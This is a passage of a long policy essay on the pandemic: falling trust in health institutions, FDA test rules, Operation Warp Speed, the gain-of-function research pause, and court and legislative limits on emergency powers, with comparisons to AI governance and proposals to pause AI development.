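Trust in doctors and scientists rose in the first weeks of the pandemic, so measuring from then makes the later fall look larger. Part of that fall was a return to normal. Gallup's figure for the medical system was only slightly lower in 2023 than in 2019, when it was 36 per cent. Pew's figure for scientists was 76 per cent in 2016 and about the same in 2025. The survey questions also differ. Someone whose trust in doctors drops from "a lot" to "some" counts as a loss in the Perlis survey, but would still count as confident in Pew's.

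Partisanship explains much of the fall in confidence in scientists. Between April 2020 and October 2023, confidence fell from 85 to 61 per cent among Republicans and from 91 to 86 per cent among Democrats. If living under a mandate were the main cause, confidence should have fallen most where mandates were strictest, but Republicans were more likely than Democrats to live in the states that banned them. Defenders of the backlash hypothesis can reply that people also react to national policy, such as the vaccine rule for large employers that President Biden announced in September 2021. But the Supreme Court blocked that rule four months later, and because it never took effect, anger at the rule is hard to separate from anger at Biden.

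The timing also leaves the cause unclear. Pew recorded a seven-point drop between November 2020 and December 2021, when vaccine mandates arrived, but so did the Delta wave, a new president and a bitter argument about the origin of the virus. Trust in the CDC had begun to fall earlier, before there was a vaccine to mandate. In KFF's polls, the share of Americans who trusted it for information about the coronavirus dropped from 83 per cent in April 2020 to 67 per cent in September, and among Republicans from 90 to 60 per cent. By September there had already been mask rules, school closures, a reversal of the advice on masks, and public disputes between President Trump and his own health officials.

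Trust in doctors fell in every group that Perlis and his colleagues examined, so party affiliation cannot be the whole explanation. Asked for their reasons, people with little trust commonly cited the pursuit of money, poor care, discrimination and the influence of outside interests. Some who cited outside interests probably had government vaccine policy in mind, but the other complaints are older than the pandemic.

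The latest decline has a different cause. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longstanding critic of vaccines, became US health secretary in February 2025 and replaced the CDC's vaccine advisers that June. Trust in the agency then fell sharply among Democrats, who had supported it throughout the pandemic. By January 2026 fewer than half of Americans trusted the CDC on vaccines, years after the last state or federal COVID-19 mandate for the general public lapsed. The 2026 figure includes people who lost trust because the agency later changed course, so it does not measure reactions to pandemic policy alone.

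The most direct evidence against mandates comes from Denmark, where Jørgensen and colleagues found that the return of vaccine passports in late 2021 increased distrust among unvaccinated people. The study, which Bardosh and colleagues cite, examined a real policy rather than a hypothetical one, and it supports the claim that compulsion alienates the people it targets. But unvaccinated people were a small minority in Denmark, while the American surveys show a loss of trust among millions of people who had chosen to be vaccinated. To find out how much of that loss mandates caused, researchers would need to have tracked the same people's trust over time in places that adopted mandates at different dates, as Karaivanov did for vaccinations. The national polls don't allow that comparison, so mandates remain a plausible contributor to the American decline, but the size of their effect is unknown.

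## Tests, vaccines and virus research: governing technology in an emergency

The US government had to decide which coronavirus tests laboratories could use, how to get vaccines made quickly and which virus experiments to pay for. Those decisions resemble AI policy more closely than lockdowns and mandates do, because they governed a technology and the organisations developing it rather than how people behaved.

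### An emergency rule that held back tests

In normal times an American hospital or university laboratory can design its own test and use it on patients without asking the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical products. The FDA has long claimed authority over these *laboratory-developed tests* but has mostly chosen not to enforce its rules on them. A separate federal programme inspects and certifies the laboratories.

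Laboratories lost that freedom for COVID-19 tests on 4 February 2020, when Alex Azar, the secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS), declared that circumstances justified *emergency use authorisation*. Such authorisation lets the FDA permit an unapproved product on weaker evidence than it usually requires. Companies selling test kits could therefore avoid the full review, but laboratories faced a review they normally didn't need, as the Congressional Research Service's *HHS Announcement on FDA Premarket Review of Laboratory-Developed Tests (LDTs)* (2020) explains. The declaration thus tightened control over laboratories' tests, which could have been introduced fastest.

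The FDA set the stricter rule because a person with an infectious disease who is wrongly cleared by a test may infect others. *Early Development and Regulation of Diagnostic Testing for COVID-19* (Sarata, 2021) notes that the FDA had applied the same requirement in earlier emergencies.

The FDA authorised a test from the CDC on the day of Azar's declaration, and authorised no other until 29 February. It assumed that dozens of public health laboratories would use the CDC's kit and that they could meet the country's needs until private developers were ready. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022) traces how that assumption failed:

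| Date in February 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 | Ten public health laboratories have reported problems with one component of the kit |
| 12 | The number has risen to 26 |
| 21 | The CDC tells the FDA that only seven public health laboratories are using the kit, but that testing is meeting the nation's needs |
| 24 | The laboratories' association asks the FDA to let some of its members use their own tests |
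| 26 | The FDA allows laboratories to leave out the component that most often failed |
| 29 | The FDA authorises New York State's test, and lets qualified laboratories use tests they have validated before it reviews them |

The FDA dealt with the CDC as the test's developer and had little contact with the laboratories meant to use it. The FDA learned from news reports that few of them were testing. Until early March, nearly all American testing went through the CDC's laboratory in Atlanta.

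Nineteen days passed between the first complaints and the change of policy. If infections doubled every three to four days, as SAGE estimated for Britain that March, they would have grown 27- to 80-fold in that time. More testing would have shown officials where the virus was spreading, though it would not have stopped this growth by itself.

### Why the CDC's kit failed

The CDC gave the job of producing its first COVID-19 test kits to a research laboratory with two or three scientists and an annual budget of $200,000 to $300,000, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC’s Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023). The laboratory's lead scientist asked for about 20 more people and got about 13, some part-time. The laboratory had never been set up to manufacture kits, so the lead scientist had to write the procedures while developing the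 product.

The scientists also needed synthetic viral material to check that the test worked. Outside manufacturers could not start for at least two weeks, so a second CDC laboratory made it at the same time and in the same space as the test's ingredients. That laboratory normally kept the two apart because viral material can contaminate the ingredients and make a test react when no virus is present. CDC scientists later concluded that contamination had occurred and the test's design may also have been flawed.

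Quality control should have caught the problem, but staff were working from about four versions of the procedures, and the CDC shipped kits before it had finished checking them. An internal review described in KQED's *CDC Report* found that laboratory officials knew the kit had a high failure rate and sent it out anyway.

The HHS Office of Inspector General also credits the CDC with producing a working test kit within two months of China publishing the virus's genome. Faulty first batches are common in new products, but the CDC's disrupted testing across the country because no other laboratory could legally offer patients an alternative.

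Laboratories also faced obstacles other than the authorisation rule. Many did not know that they could apply for authorisation themselves. Others lacked patient samples to validate a test. In the inspector general's survey, 173 of the 226 developers who had tried to obtain validation material found it at least somewhat challenging. In the first week after the FDA relaxed the rule, only seven laboratories told the agency that they would start testing. The total reached 65 by late March and 245 by 11 May. This pattern suggests that an earlier change would have helped, but that a few large laboratories would have provided most of the extra capacity at first.

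### From too strict to too loose

In March the FDA relaxed its rules further, allowing companies to sell antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection, without authorisation. Companies had to validate the tests, notify the agency and include certain information. By the end of April, 164 commercial antibody tests were on the market, some of them unreliable. On 4 May the FDA again required their manufacturers to apply for authorisation. The HHS Office of Inspector General concluded that the agency's efforts to make tests available sometimes compromised their quality.

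The dispute then divided HHS and the FDA. In August 2020 HHS announced that the FDA could not require advance review of laboratory-developed tests without formal rulemaking. The FDA responded in October by declining to review even tests that laboratories submitted voluntarily, and HHS ordered it to resume. In November 2021, under a new president, HHS restored the review requirement, the American Hospital Association's news service reported (AHA 2021). Laboratories therefore worked under several sets of rules in less than two years of the same emergency.

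The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later recommended that the FDA adopt a defined policy on when it will waive enforcement, according to MedTech Dive. That would address uncertainty about the rules, but the authority to issue emergency authorisations has no sunset clause. A declaration permitting them lasts until the health secretary ends it, and FDA's *Notifications and Emergency Use Authorizations* lists the declarations for MERS, Zika and Ebola as still in force.

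### Operation Warp Speed

The government spread its vaccine programme across several suppliers. HHS and the Department of Defense announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020, aiming to produce 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. They backed six vaccines of three types, and two of those types had never been used in a licensed vaccine. If one type proved unsafe, ineffective or hard to manufacture, another might still succeed.

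| Company | How the vaccine works | First US authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | Genetic instructions (mRNA) for making a viral protein | 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | 18 December 2020 |
| Janssen | A harmless virus carries the instructions | 27 February 2021 |
| Novavax | Contains the viral protein itself | July 2022 |
| AstraZeneca | A harmless virus carries the instructions | None |
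| Sanofi/GSK | Contains the viral protein itself | None |

Vaccine companies usually test in stages and wait for good results before paying for the next stage, because each costs more than the last. They also delay large-scale manufacturing until they expect to have a vaccine to sell. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes how the programme shortened this process. Companies combined or overlapped some trial stages, ran some animal studies alongside human trials, and began mass production before they knew whether their vaccines worked, even though they would have to throw the doses away if the trials failed.

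Public money made that gamble affordable. Between March and November 2020 the government awarded an estimated $12.8 billion to develop, manufacture or buy the first 600 million doses, or about $21 a dose, according to GAO's *Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021). By mid-March 2021 it had committed at least $20 billion. The contracts divided the risk differently. Five companies received money for development and in return let officials into their factories. Pfizer took no federal development money, but the government agreed to buy 100 million doses at $19.50 each if the FDA authorised its vaccine.

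The companies developed the vaccines quickly without shrinking the trials. Pfizer's main trial enrolled about 44,000 people and Moderna's about 30,000. Both companies first checked safety and immune response in small groups, as they would in normal times. The law required only a reasonable belief that a vaccine "may be effective", but the FDA demanded clear evidence from at least one large, well-designed trial. It also wanted about two months of safety monitoring after the second dose, although President Trump complained that this would delay authorisation until after the November election. Both vaccines proved about 95 per cent effective against symptomatic illness.

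The first Americans outside the trials received a vaccine on 14 December 2020, less than a year after scientists sequenced the virus. Production was slower than planned, and by 31 January 2021 companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a fifth of the 300 million target. State officials complained that they often did not know how many doses they would get or when. But by 27 March, 91.7 million people had received at least one dose.

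### How much of the benefit belongs to the programme

Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million COVID-19 deaths worldwide in their first year, or 19.8 million when they used excess deaths to allow for unreported ones. Meagan Fitzpatrick and colleagues estimated that vaccines prevented more than 3 million deaths in the United States by November 2022. In 2025, John Ioannidis and colleagues used more cautious assumptions about how deadly infection was and how well the vaccines protected people. Their worldwide estimate was much lower, at about 2.5 million deaths prevented up to October 2024, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 4 million.

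These studies compare the real pandemic with one in which nobody had a vaccine. Watson's model also assumes that people would have mixed just as much without vaccines, so it leaves out voluntary caution, as Flaxman's estimate for lockdowns does.

None of the figures measures what Operation Warp Speed added. Pfizer would still have developed its vaccine, and other governments were funding vaccines too. Without the programme, vaccines would have arrived later or in smaller quantities, but nobody knows by how much. Even so, the programme would have been a bargain if it accounted for only a small share of the benefit. One per cent of Fitzpatrick's estimate is 30,000 lives, so the $20 billion comes to about $670,000 per death prevented. US agencies typically value preventing a death at around $10 million. Later purchases raised the bill, but not by enough to change the conclusion.

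The programme shows that a government can speed up a technology when it knows what it wants and is willing to pay for projects even though some will fail. By December 2020 officials had also invoked the Defense Production Act on 18 supply contracts, which obliged suppliers to put vaccine orders ahead of other orders. Army engineers oversaw factory construction, and the State Department sped up visas for foreign technicians.

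The vaccine effort provides little evidence about whether a government can make companies stop a project. The vaccine makers wanted to do the work the government was paying for, and success brought them revenue and prestige. A company ordered to halt a profitable project has reason to resist, hide its work or move it abroad. Officials could also count doses and measure how well they worked, but accidents prevented by a ban are hard to count.

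### The pause on dangerous virus research

The US government tried to stop one line of research, known as *gain-of-function*, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. Much of it is harmless, but some experiments make a pathogen more dangerous to people. Supporters argue that these experiments help scientists recognise natural threats and prepare vaccines. Opponents fear that an accident or theft could start a pandemic.

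The argument intensified in 2011, when bird-flu experiments became public. In 2012 the US government adopted an oversight policy for research that could be misused, based on a list of pathogens and types of experiment. In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories disclosed several safety failures, including forgotten vials of smallpox. On 17 October the White House paused new federal funding for certain gain-of-function studies of influenza, SARS and MERS, and asked researchers already doing such work to stop voluntarily.

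The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, halted 21 projects. It later exempted ten of them, including several on MERS, which was causing outbreaks at the time. The pause applied only to federal money, so private and foreign laboratories could continue.

NIH lifted the pause on funding for certain gain-of-function research on 19 December 2017, after a little more than three years. The White House had said from the start that the pause would last only while experts assessed the risks. In 2016 a federal advisory board concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight, and it recommended case-by-case review. HHS adopted such a system the day the pause ended. An HHS committee would review proposals expected to create, transfer or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens before NIH could fund them.

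The pause worked as designed, and its designers had not planned a permanent ban, so it did not simply collapse under pressure. But no law backed it, and there was no agreed finding that would have justified keeping it. Once the advisers preferred review to prohibition, officials had little reason to continue the pause.

### Why the definition keeps changing

NIH officials decided which proposals to refer to the HHS review committee, which had examined only a handful by early 2023. That January, the GAO criticised HHS for not explaining how likely a dangerous result had to be before a proposal needed review.

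The difficulty became public in 2021, when Senator Rand Paul accused Anthony Fauci of funding gain-of-function research in Wuhan, the Chinese city where COVID-19 first appeared. Fauci denied it. Paul used the term broadly, while Fauci relied on the narrower definition in the 2017 rules, so each could call the other wrong without settling whether the experiments had been too risky.

Any rule that defines hazardous research before the work starts has to depend on a prediction, because scientists do experiments to find out what will happen. The same experiment may also both help a vaccine developer and create a hazard. A list of pathogens is easy to apply but misses anything not on it. A definition based on risk covers more but leaves room for disagreement, often between the researcher who wants the grant and the official who has to approve it.

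In May 2024, the Biden administration published a policy meant to combine the two older systems. Universities had prepared for it, but on 5 May 2025, the day before it was to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order requiring his science office to revise or replace it within 120 days (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). The order also suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime.

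The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), a fact sheet on the order, said that researchers had used "subjective interpretation" to evade earlier policies. The new policy missed its September 2025 deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The White House released the policy on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months late.

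### The rules in 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at home or abroad, and for life sciences research in countries of concern or with foreign institutions or individuals of concern. Scientists whose work might turn out to be dangerous must submit it to a new independent review body, which must confirm that the ban doesn't cover it before an agency can fund it. If an approved project produces signs of a prohibited result, its leader must stop work at once and notify the funder within 24 hours. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

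The policy moves from lists to a definition based on risk, as Cobb (2026) explains for a federation of biological societies in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*. The definition leaves a good deal to judgement. The ban covers work with a "substantial risk" of certain outcomes that could also have "significant negative societal consequences", while the review requirement applies where experts would see a "non-trivial" likelihood of such outcomes. The policy sets no numerical threshold for "substantial" or "non-trivial". According to the introduction, some research should not take place "in any circumstance", but under a footnote to the definition, reviewers should weigh the possible benefit to vaccines and treatments. Researchers still make the first assessment of their own proposals, although the review body may audit up to a quarter of those they declare safe.

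A declared public health emergency allows agencies to ask for a faster review of research needed in the response, with a target of 30 days instead of 90. In 2020, an emergency declaration had the opposite effect on laboratory tests.

The new system is not fully in operation. The policy called for the review body to be set up by October 2026, guidance to institutions by November, and local review committees by January 2027. The 2025 suspension stays in force until agencies have issued their rules and the review process exists. Privately funded research remains largely outside the policy, and its drafters acknowledge that stopping all such work would require legislation. A future president could replace the policy, as Trump replaced Biden's.

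The policy mentions AI only briefly. Its ban does not cover purely computational work, including the use of software to design new organisms, unless the work involves a country, institution or person of concern. Creating such an organism in a laboratory falls under the normal rules. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor developments involving both AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this approach with an outright ban.

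### Borrowing these cases for AI

Some proposals to restrain AI cite the vaccine effort as a precedent. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites "pandemic-era vaccine coordination" as a model for its approach, along with the nuclear non-proliferation regime. The paper proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a system to prevent anyone in the world from training an AI model with more than a set amount of computing power. Governments would track advanced chips, license their buyers and require hardware that enforces the limit. One co-author works for PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to developing the most powerful AI.

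The vaccine precedent supports the plan's proposal to develop new hardware. Much of that hardware is not ready to deploy, and a government could pay several companies to develop competing versions at once, as it did with vaccines. But the precedent does not show that countries would agree to a limit or that companies would obey it. Non-proliferation is a more relevant comparison for those questions, because it involves inspections and states that may want to cheat.

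The pathogen rules are a closer American parallel, but they rely on control over funding, which would be weaker for AI. NIH could halt projects by withholding grants, but the leading AI companies raise most of their money privately. A government would need legal authority over the companies or their chips, which the AI shutdown bills of 2026 are meant to provide.

Al Ramiah and colleagues avoid one problem with the pathogen rules by using a trigger that inspectors can measure, the number of calculations used in training. They give 10^25 as an example of an initial ceiling. They prefer this to testing what a model can do, because tests may miss dangers that nobody has thought to look for. Like a list of pathogens, though, a computing limit is clear but only loosely related to the danger. It also goes out of date as better methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing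 power. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel revise the limit regularly and that regulators be able to change it quickly. A company planning a large training run would then have to allow for the limit falling before the run began.

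## How courts and legislatures limited emergency powers

Most governments gave up their emergency powers after the pandemic, often late, although critics warn that governments never do. The main temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act expired in March 2022, as its sunset clause required, a month after England dropped its last domestic restrictions. In the United States, governors had lifted most of their first stay-at-home orders by July 2020, but the national emergency that President Trump declared in March 2020 ran until April 2023, and a separate public health emergency ran until May. Both continued for months after President Biden said on television in September 2022 that the pandemic was over.

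Some governments used their emergency powers for other purposes. In August 2022 Biden relied on the COVID-19 emergency to announce a mass cancellation of student debt. American border officials used a public health law known as Title 42 to expel migrants without hearing their asylum claims. The expulsions continued until May 2023, more than a year after the CDC had concluded that the policy was no longer needed. Hungary's government let its pandemic emergency lapse in 2022 only after declaring a new one over the war in Ukraine, which allowed it to keep ruling by decree.

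The restrictions on daily life ended, but some of the legal declarations behind them stayed in force and could be used for other purposes. Courts and legislatures tried to prevent this in different ways, and several of their rulings and reforms would apply to any kind of emergency.

### Deference, from 1905 to the summer of 2020

American judges started from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), a smallpox case. A Massachusetts statute let a town's board of health require vaccination if the board thought it necessary for public health or safety, and set a $5 fine for adults who refused. In February 1902, with smallpox spreading in Cambridge, the city's board ordered vaccination for every resident who had not been successfully vaccinated since March 1897. Henning Jacobson refused. He said an earlier vaccination had made him seriously ill. He also offered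 evidence that vaccination was dangerous, but the trial court excluded that evidence as immaterial.

Justice John Marshall Harlan upheld the fine. Some doctors doubted vaccination, he reasoned, but choosing between medical theories was the legislature's job, not a judge's or jury's. A court could strike down a health law only if the law had "no real or substantial relation" to public health or plainly invaded a constitutional right. Harlan allowed that a board might act so arbitrarily, or go so far beyond what safety required, that judges would have to intervene. He also did not read the law as requiring vaccination for an adult whose health made it dangerous.

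Almost any sincere public health measure would pass that test. In May 2020 a church challenged California's cap on worship attendance, set at a quarter of a building's capacity or 100 people, whichever was lower. In July another church challenged Nevada's cap of 50. The Supreme Court refused to intervene in either case. In the California case, Chief Justice John Roberts cited *Jacobson* and deferred to officials because the emergency was new and little was known about the disease. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg supplied the fifth vote both times, as The Regulatory Review's *Religious Freedom or Pandemic Safety?* (2021) points out.

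### Worship in New York

Ruth Bader Ginsburg died in September 2020, and Amy Coney Barrett replaced her on the Supreme Court. SCOTUSblog's *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn, New York v. Cuomo* (2020) records the court's 5–4 vote on 25 November to block New York's limits on religious services. Governor Andrew Cuomo, using emergency powers under state law, had colour-coded areas by the severity of their outbreaks. Religious services could admit up to 10 people in red zones and 25 in orange zones.

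The majority asked whether the order respected the First Amendment, which protects religious practice, not whether New York's statute allowed it. In a red zone, businesses that the state classed as essential, including acupuncturists and camp grounds, could admit as many people as they wished. In an orange zone, even non-essential businesses could decide how many people to admit. Because the order treated worship worse than these businesses, it had to survive *strict scrutiny*, meaning it had to be narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. The majority thought it failed. The congregations had held services for months without an outbreak, and the state could have tied the limit to the size of the building, since almost all of the 26 churches affected could seat at least 500 people. In the opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, the justices wrote that they "are not public health experts"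 but still had a duty to examine the need for so drastic a measure.

The outcome depended on which activities the justices compared with worship. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, chose cinemas and concert halls, where people also sit together for a long time. New York had closed those altogether, so by that comparison it treated churches favorably. Justice Brett Kavanaugh replied that a state can't justify treating worship worse than some businesses by pointing out that it treats other businesses even worse. Sotomayor's comparison makes more epidemiological sense, since shoppers come and go. But the state had not shown that ten people was the most it could safely allow in a church with 1,000 seats.

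Justice Neil Gorsuch attacked the earlier deference. Roberts had justified it in May on the ground that the disease was new, but Gorsuch wrote that this rationale had expired by late November. He also thought judges had misread *Jacobson*, because the objector in that case could pay a modest fine or claim an exemption, while Cuomo could nearly close a church for as long as he chose. The same reasoning applies to repeated extensions of school closures.

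The case also showed how hard it is for courts to review short-lived orders. Cuomo had moved the areas in question to a less restrictive colour zone shortly before the ruling, and the dissenters saw no need to act. The majority ruled anyway because he could move them back. If courts declined to rule in such cases, a governor could avoid review by lifting an order whenever judges were about to decide and imposing it again later.

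### Orders that the statute did not cover

Most of the other major defeats for officials concerned their authority under a statute, not whether the measure worked.

On 13 May 2020, in *Wisconsin Legislature v. Palm*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court struck down the state's stay-at-home order by four votes to three. Andrea Palm, who ran the state's health department, had extended the order in April under a statute that lets the department act against communicable disease. The majority held that an order binding everyone in the state was a "rule", so Palm should have used the procedure for emergency rules, which lets legislators suspend them. They also held that closing businesses and confining people to their homes went beyond the statute. Some bars reopened that night. Economists who later compared Wisconsin with other states found no clear effect of the ruling on how much people stayed at home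 or on infections, which fits the evidence that fear kept more people at home than orders did.

Wisconsin law ends an emergency declaration after 60 days unless the legislature extends it, but the governor, Tony Evers, declared a new emergency each time one ran out. When legislators revoked a declaration in February 2021, he issued another the same day. The state supreme court ruled in March, again by four to three, that he could not start a new 60-day period for the same pandemic.

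The first big test of emergency powers in the federal courts was over evictions. The Public Health Service Act of 1944 lets officials issue regulations they judge necessary to stop disease from spreading between states, and it gives examples such as fumigating and destroying infected animals. In September 2020 the CDC used the Act to ban the eviction of many tenants who could not pay their rent, reasoning that they would otherwise crowd into shelters or relatives' homes and spread the virus. Congress extended the ban once, for a month, and the CDC then renewed it repeatedly on its own. In June 2021 Justice Kavanaugh warned that a further extension would need an act of Congress. The CDC issued a new ban in August anyway, for counties with substantial or high transmission.

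Six justices blocked the eviction ban that month in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS*. They read the statute's list of examples as limiting it to measures that act directly on the disease, whereas an eviction ban affected the disease only through a chain of later events. They added that Congress must speak clearly to let an agency decide matters of "vast economic and political significance", a rule lawyers call the *major questions doctrine*. The majority accepted that the public had a strong interest in fighting the virus, but did not think this interest allowed the CDC to exceed its legal authority.

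On 13 January 2022 the Supreme Court decided two vaccine cases and reached opposite results. *NFIB v. OSHA* concerned a rule from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator. The rule required employers with at least 100 staff to make them either get vaccinated or wear a mask and take a weekly test, and it covered about 84 million people. OSHA relied on a 1970 statute that lets it issue an emergency standard without the usual consultation if workers face a "grave danger" from a new hazard. Six justices blocked the rule, holding that the statute concerns workplace dangers, while people could catch COVID-19 anywhere. OSHA had never made a similar rule. The agency expected it to save more than 6,500 lives, but the majority said that elected representatives should weigh lives against the burdens. The three dissenters replied that OSHA can undoubtedly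 require fire exits, even though fires also happen outside work.

*Biden v. Missouri* concerned a vaccination requirement for staff at hospitals and nursing homes that take money from Medicare and Medicaid, the federal health insurance programmes. The health secretary had made vaccination a condition of that funding, with medical and religious exemptions. The programmes' statutes let the secretary set conditions to protect patients' health and safety, and hospitals already had to follow detailed federal rules on preventing infection. Five justices let the requirement stand. Only Roberts and Kavanaugh voted against the OSHA rule and for this one. Although the vaccines were the same, the cases came out differently because one statute was about protecting patients from the people who treat them and the other was about hazards at work.

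In *Learning Resources and the New Emergency Law*, published in Notice & Comment, Berkeley law professor Elena Chachko describes these rulings as part of a wider change. American courts used to side with presidents who invoked emergency statutes, which were mostly aimed at foreign targets. Presidents then began to use them at home, against companies with good lawyers. The Supreme Court rejected Biden's student debt plan in 2023, and in February 2026 it held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorise tariffs. Customs officials expect to refund about $166 billion in tariffs.

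Chachko welcomes the results but dislikes the major questions doctrine. A real emergency nearly always raises questions of great economic and political importance, and legislators write emergency statutes in vague terms because they can't predict what will happen. A court that demands clear authority for every major step could therefore disable such statutes when the country needs them. She would instead have judges ask whether a narrower law already governs the subject and, if so, presume that the broad emergency law does not override it. Under either approach, a court would be much more likely to uphold an order stopping an AI company if it relied on a law that names that power than if it relied on an old, broadly worded statute.

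### Gorsuch's complaint, and what the Court left undecided

In May 2023, when the Court disposed of a dispute over the Title 42 expulsions, Gorsuch criticized the emergency measures taken during the pandemic. Several states had wanted to keep the expulsions because of the number of people crossing the border. Gorsuch objected that this used one emergency to deal with another, and he thought the Court had been wrong to help by leaving the policy in force the previous December. He also listed the closing of churches, schools and businesses, the eviction ban and the vaccine mandates, and wrote that Americans may have experienced "the greatest intrusions on civil liberties in the peacetime history of this country".

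The comparison is hard to defend, since that peacetime history includes slavery and legal segregation. He had a stronger case when he complained that legislatures had too often stayed silent while executives issued decrees, and that courts had been slow to step in. He also accepted that quick executive action is sometimes necessary. No other justice joined the statement, which had no legal effect.

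Despite these rulings, the Supreme Court has been reluctant to ask whether there was an emergency at all. Ilya Somin, a law professor at George Mason University who helped to litigate the tariff case, points out in *Justice Gorsuch on Abuse of Emergency Powers* (2026) that the Court ruled against the president on other grounds in the tariff, National Guard and student debt cases. He wants judges to decide both what a word like "emergency" means in a statute and whether the facts fit it. The usual objection is that executives know more about threats than judges do. That objection would have been strong in March 2020, when few would have wanted a judge to decide whether intensive care units were about to fill, but it is weaker for a declaration in its third year, when the evidence is public.

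### Legislatures against governors

The National Conference of State Legislatures counted more than 300 bills on emergency powers in American states in 2021. Most failed, but 15 states enacted limits on their governors, according to Schwab's *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers* (2026). Schwab calculates that these states and Michigan, where the state supreme court curtailed the governor's powers in 2020, together hold about 43 per cent of the American population. Some of the new laws set time limits, as short as ten days, or require legislators to approve any extension. Others forbid particular measures in an emergency, such as closing businesses, restricting worship or changing gun rules.

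Pennsylvania amended its constitution to limit the governor's emergency powers. In June 2020 the Republican-controlled legislature passed a resolution to end the emergency that Governor Tom Wolf, a Democrat, had declared. The state supreme court ruled that Wolf could veto the resolution, and legislators lacked the two-thirds majority in each chamber needed to override him. They turned to constitutional amendments, which go to the voters and which a governor cannot veto. In May 2021 voters narrowly approved two. One ends any emergency declaration after 21 days unless the legislature extends it, and the other lets a simple majority in both chambers end a declaration at any time. Legislators used the new power within weeks to end the COVID-19 emergency.

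Gregory Schwab, Wolf's former general counsel, calls the national reaction a "shortsighted and constitutionally suspect overcorrection". He distinguishes limits that make a governor answerable from limits that stop the state from responding. He imagines tornadoes breaching a dam in Kentucky. The governor's emergency declaration would expire after 30 days unless the part-time legislature extended it, and federal aid in practice depends on the declaration staying in force. He also argues that a governor elected by the whole state has a better claim to speak for the majority than legislators from gerrymandered districts.

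Events since 2021 offer some support to both sides. Pennsylvania's emergency over opioid deaths, in force since 2018, lapsed in August 2021 because legislators did not renew it, an unintended loss of the kind Schwab fears. But when a motorway bridge collapsed in Philadelphia in June 2023, the state reopened the road well within the 21-day limit. Kentucky's part-time legislature was evidently able to convene in September 2021 to consider the COVID-19 emergency and choose which powers to keep. It extended the declaration until January and scrapped the statewide mask rule for schools. Schwab leaves it to later research to determine whether the new limits have made emergency responses rarer or worse.

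Schwab's argument about majorities is weakest in his own state, where the amendments won a statewide vote, though in a low-turnout primary. The case for reform also does not depend on governors having acted in bad faith. Boucek and colleagues had noted that many legislatures could end a whole emergency but could not cancel a single order. A legislator who objected only to a rule on restaurants had to either leave it in place or cut off disaster funds too. Schwab would partly address this problem by having legislatures convene automatically in an emergency, requiring governors to report more, and letting legislators change particular orders. He disagrees with the reformers mainly about what should happen if the legislature does nothing, which would let the emergency continue under his plan but end it under Pennsylvania's.

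### States of emergency around the world

Many governments imposed restrictions without declaring an emergency. In *Emergency Powers in Response to COVID-19*, Lundgren, Klamberg and colleagues (2020) found that 79 of 180 countries did not declare a state of emergency between January and 12 June 2020. Of the 101 that did, Italy was first, on 31 January. Nearly all the others followed between early March and early April, although the virus had by then spread much further in some than in others.

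One study tested three explanations for why governments declared emergencies during the pandemic. Governments might copy their neighbours. Weak democracies might declare emergencies most often, because established democracies face political risks in declaring them and dictatorships do not need them. Poorly prepared health systems might also leave a government with no alternative. The statistical analysis supported a role for neighbours and regime type, and gave less support to preparedness. Emergencies were widespread in Latin America and rare in South Asia, for example, but neighbours also share trade, travel and legal traditions, so such clusters do not prove that one government copied another. Still, if the danger itself had driven the decision, exposure and preparedness should have mattered more.

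International human rights law already allows governments to restrict movement and assembly for public health if the restriction has a basis in law and is necessary and proportionate. For that reason, the legal scholar Martin Scheinin, whom Lundgren and colleagues quote, recommended that governments stay within their ordinary powers. England imposed its lockdown under an ordinary public health act, so counting emergency declarations is a poor way to measure how much power executives took.

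*The Bound Executive* (2021), by Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg, surveyed more than a hundred countries to test the view, associated with the American scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, that legislatures and courts can't restrain an executive in a crisis. It found a good deal of restraint. Courts insisted on proper procedure, reviewed whether restrictions were proportionate and sometimes ordered governments to do more against the virus. Legislatures passed new laws or supervised existing ones, and regional governments resisted national ones. This is evidence against the claim that emergencies always free the executive, but it does not show that the restraint was enough, because a court that strikes down one order may leave many others in force, and judges in Hungary did little to stop rule by decree.

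Canada provides the clearest case of judges deciding whether an emergency existed. In early 2022 lorry drivers and others protesting against vaccine mandates blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings. On 14 February Justin Trudeau's government invoked the Emergencies Act of 1988 for the first time. The government banned some gatherings and had banks freeze more than 200 accounts without court orders. It revoked the emergency nine days later. A government can invoke the Act only if there is a threat to the security of Canada, as defined in the country's intelligence law, and no other law is adequate. In this case the threat had to involve serious violence for a political purpose.

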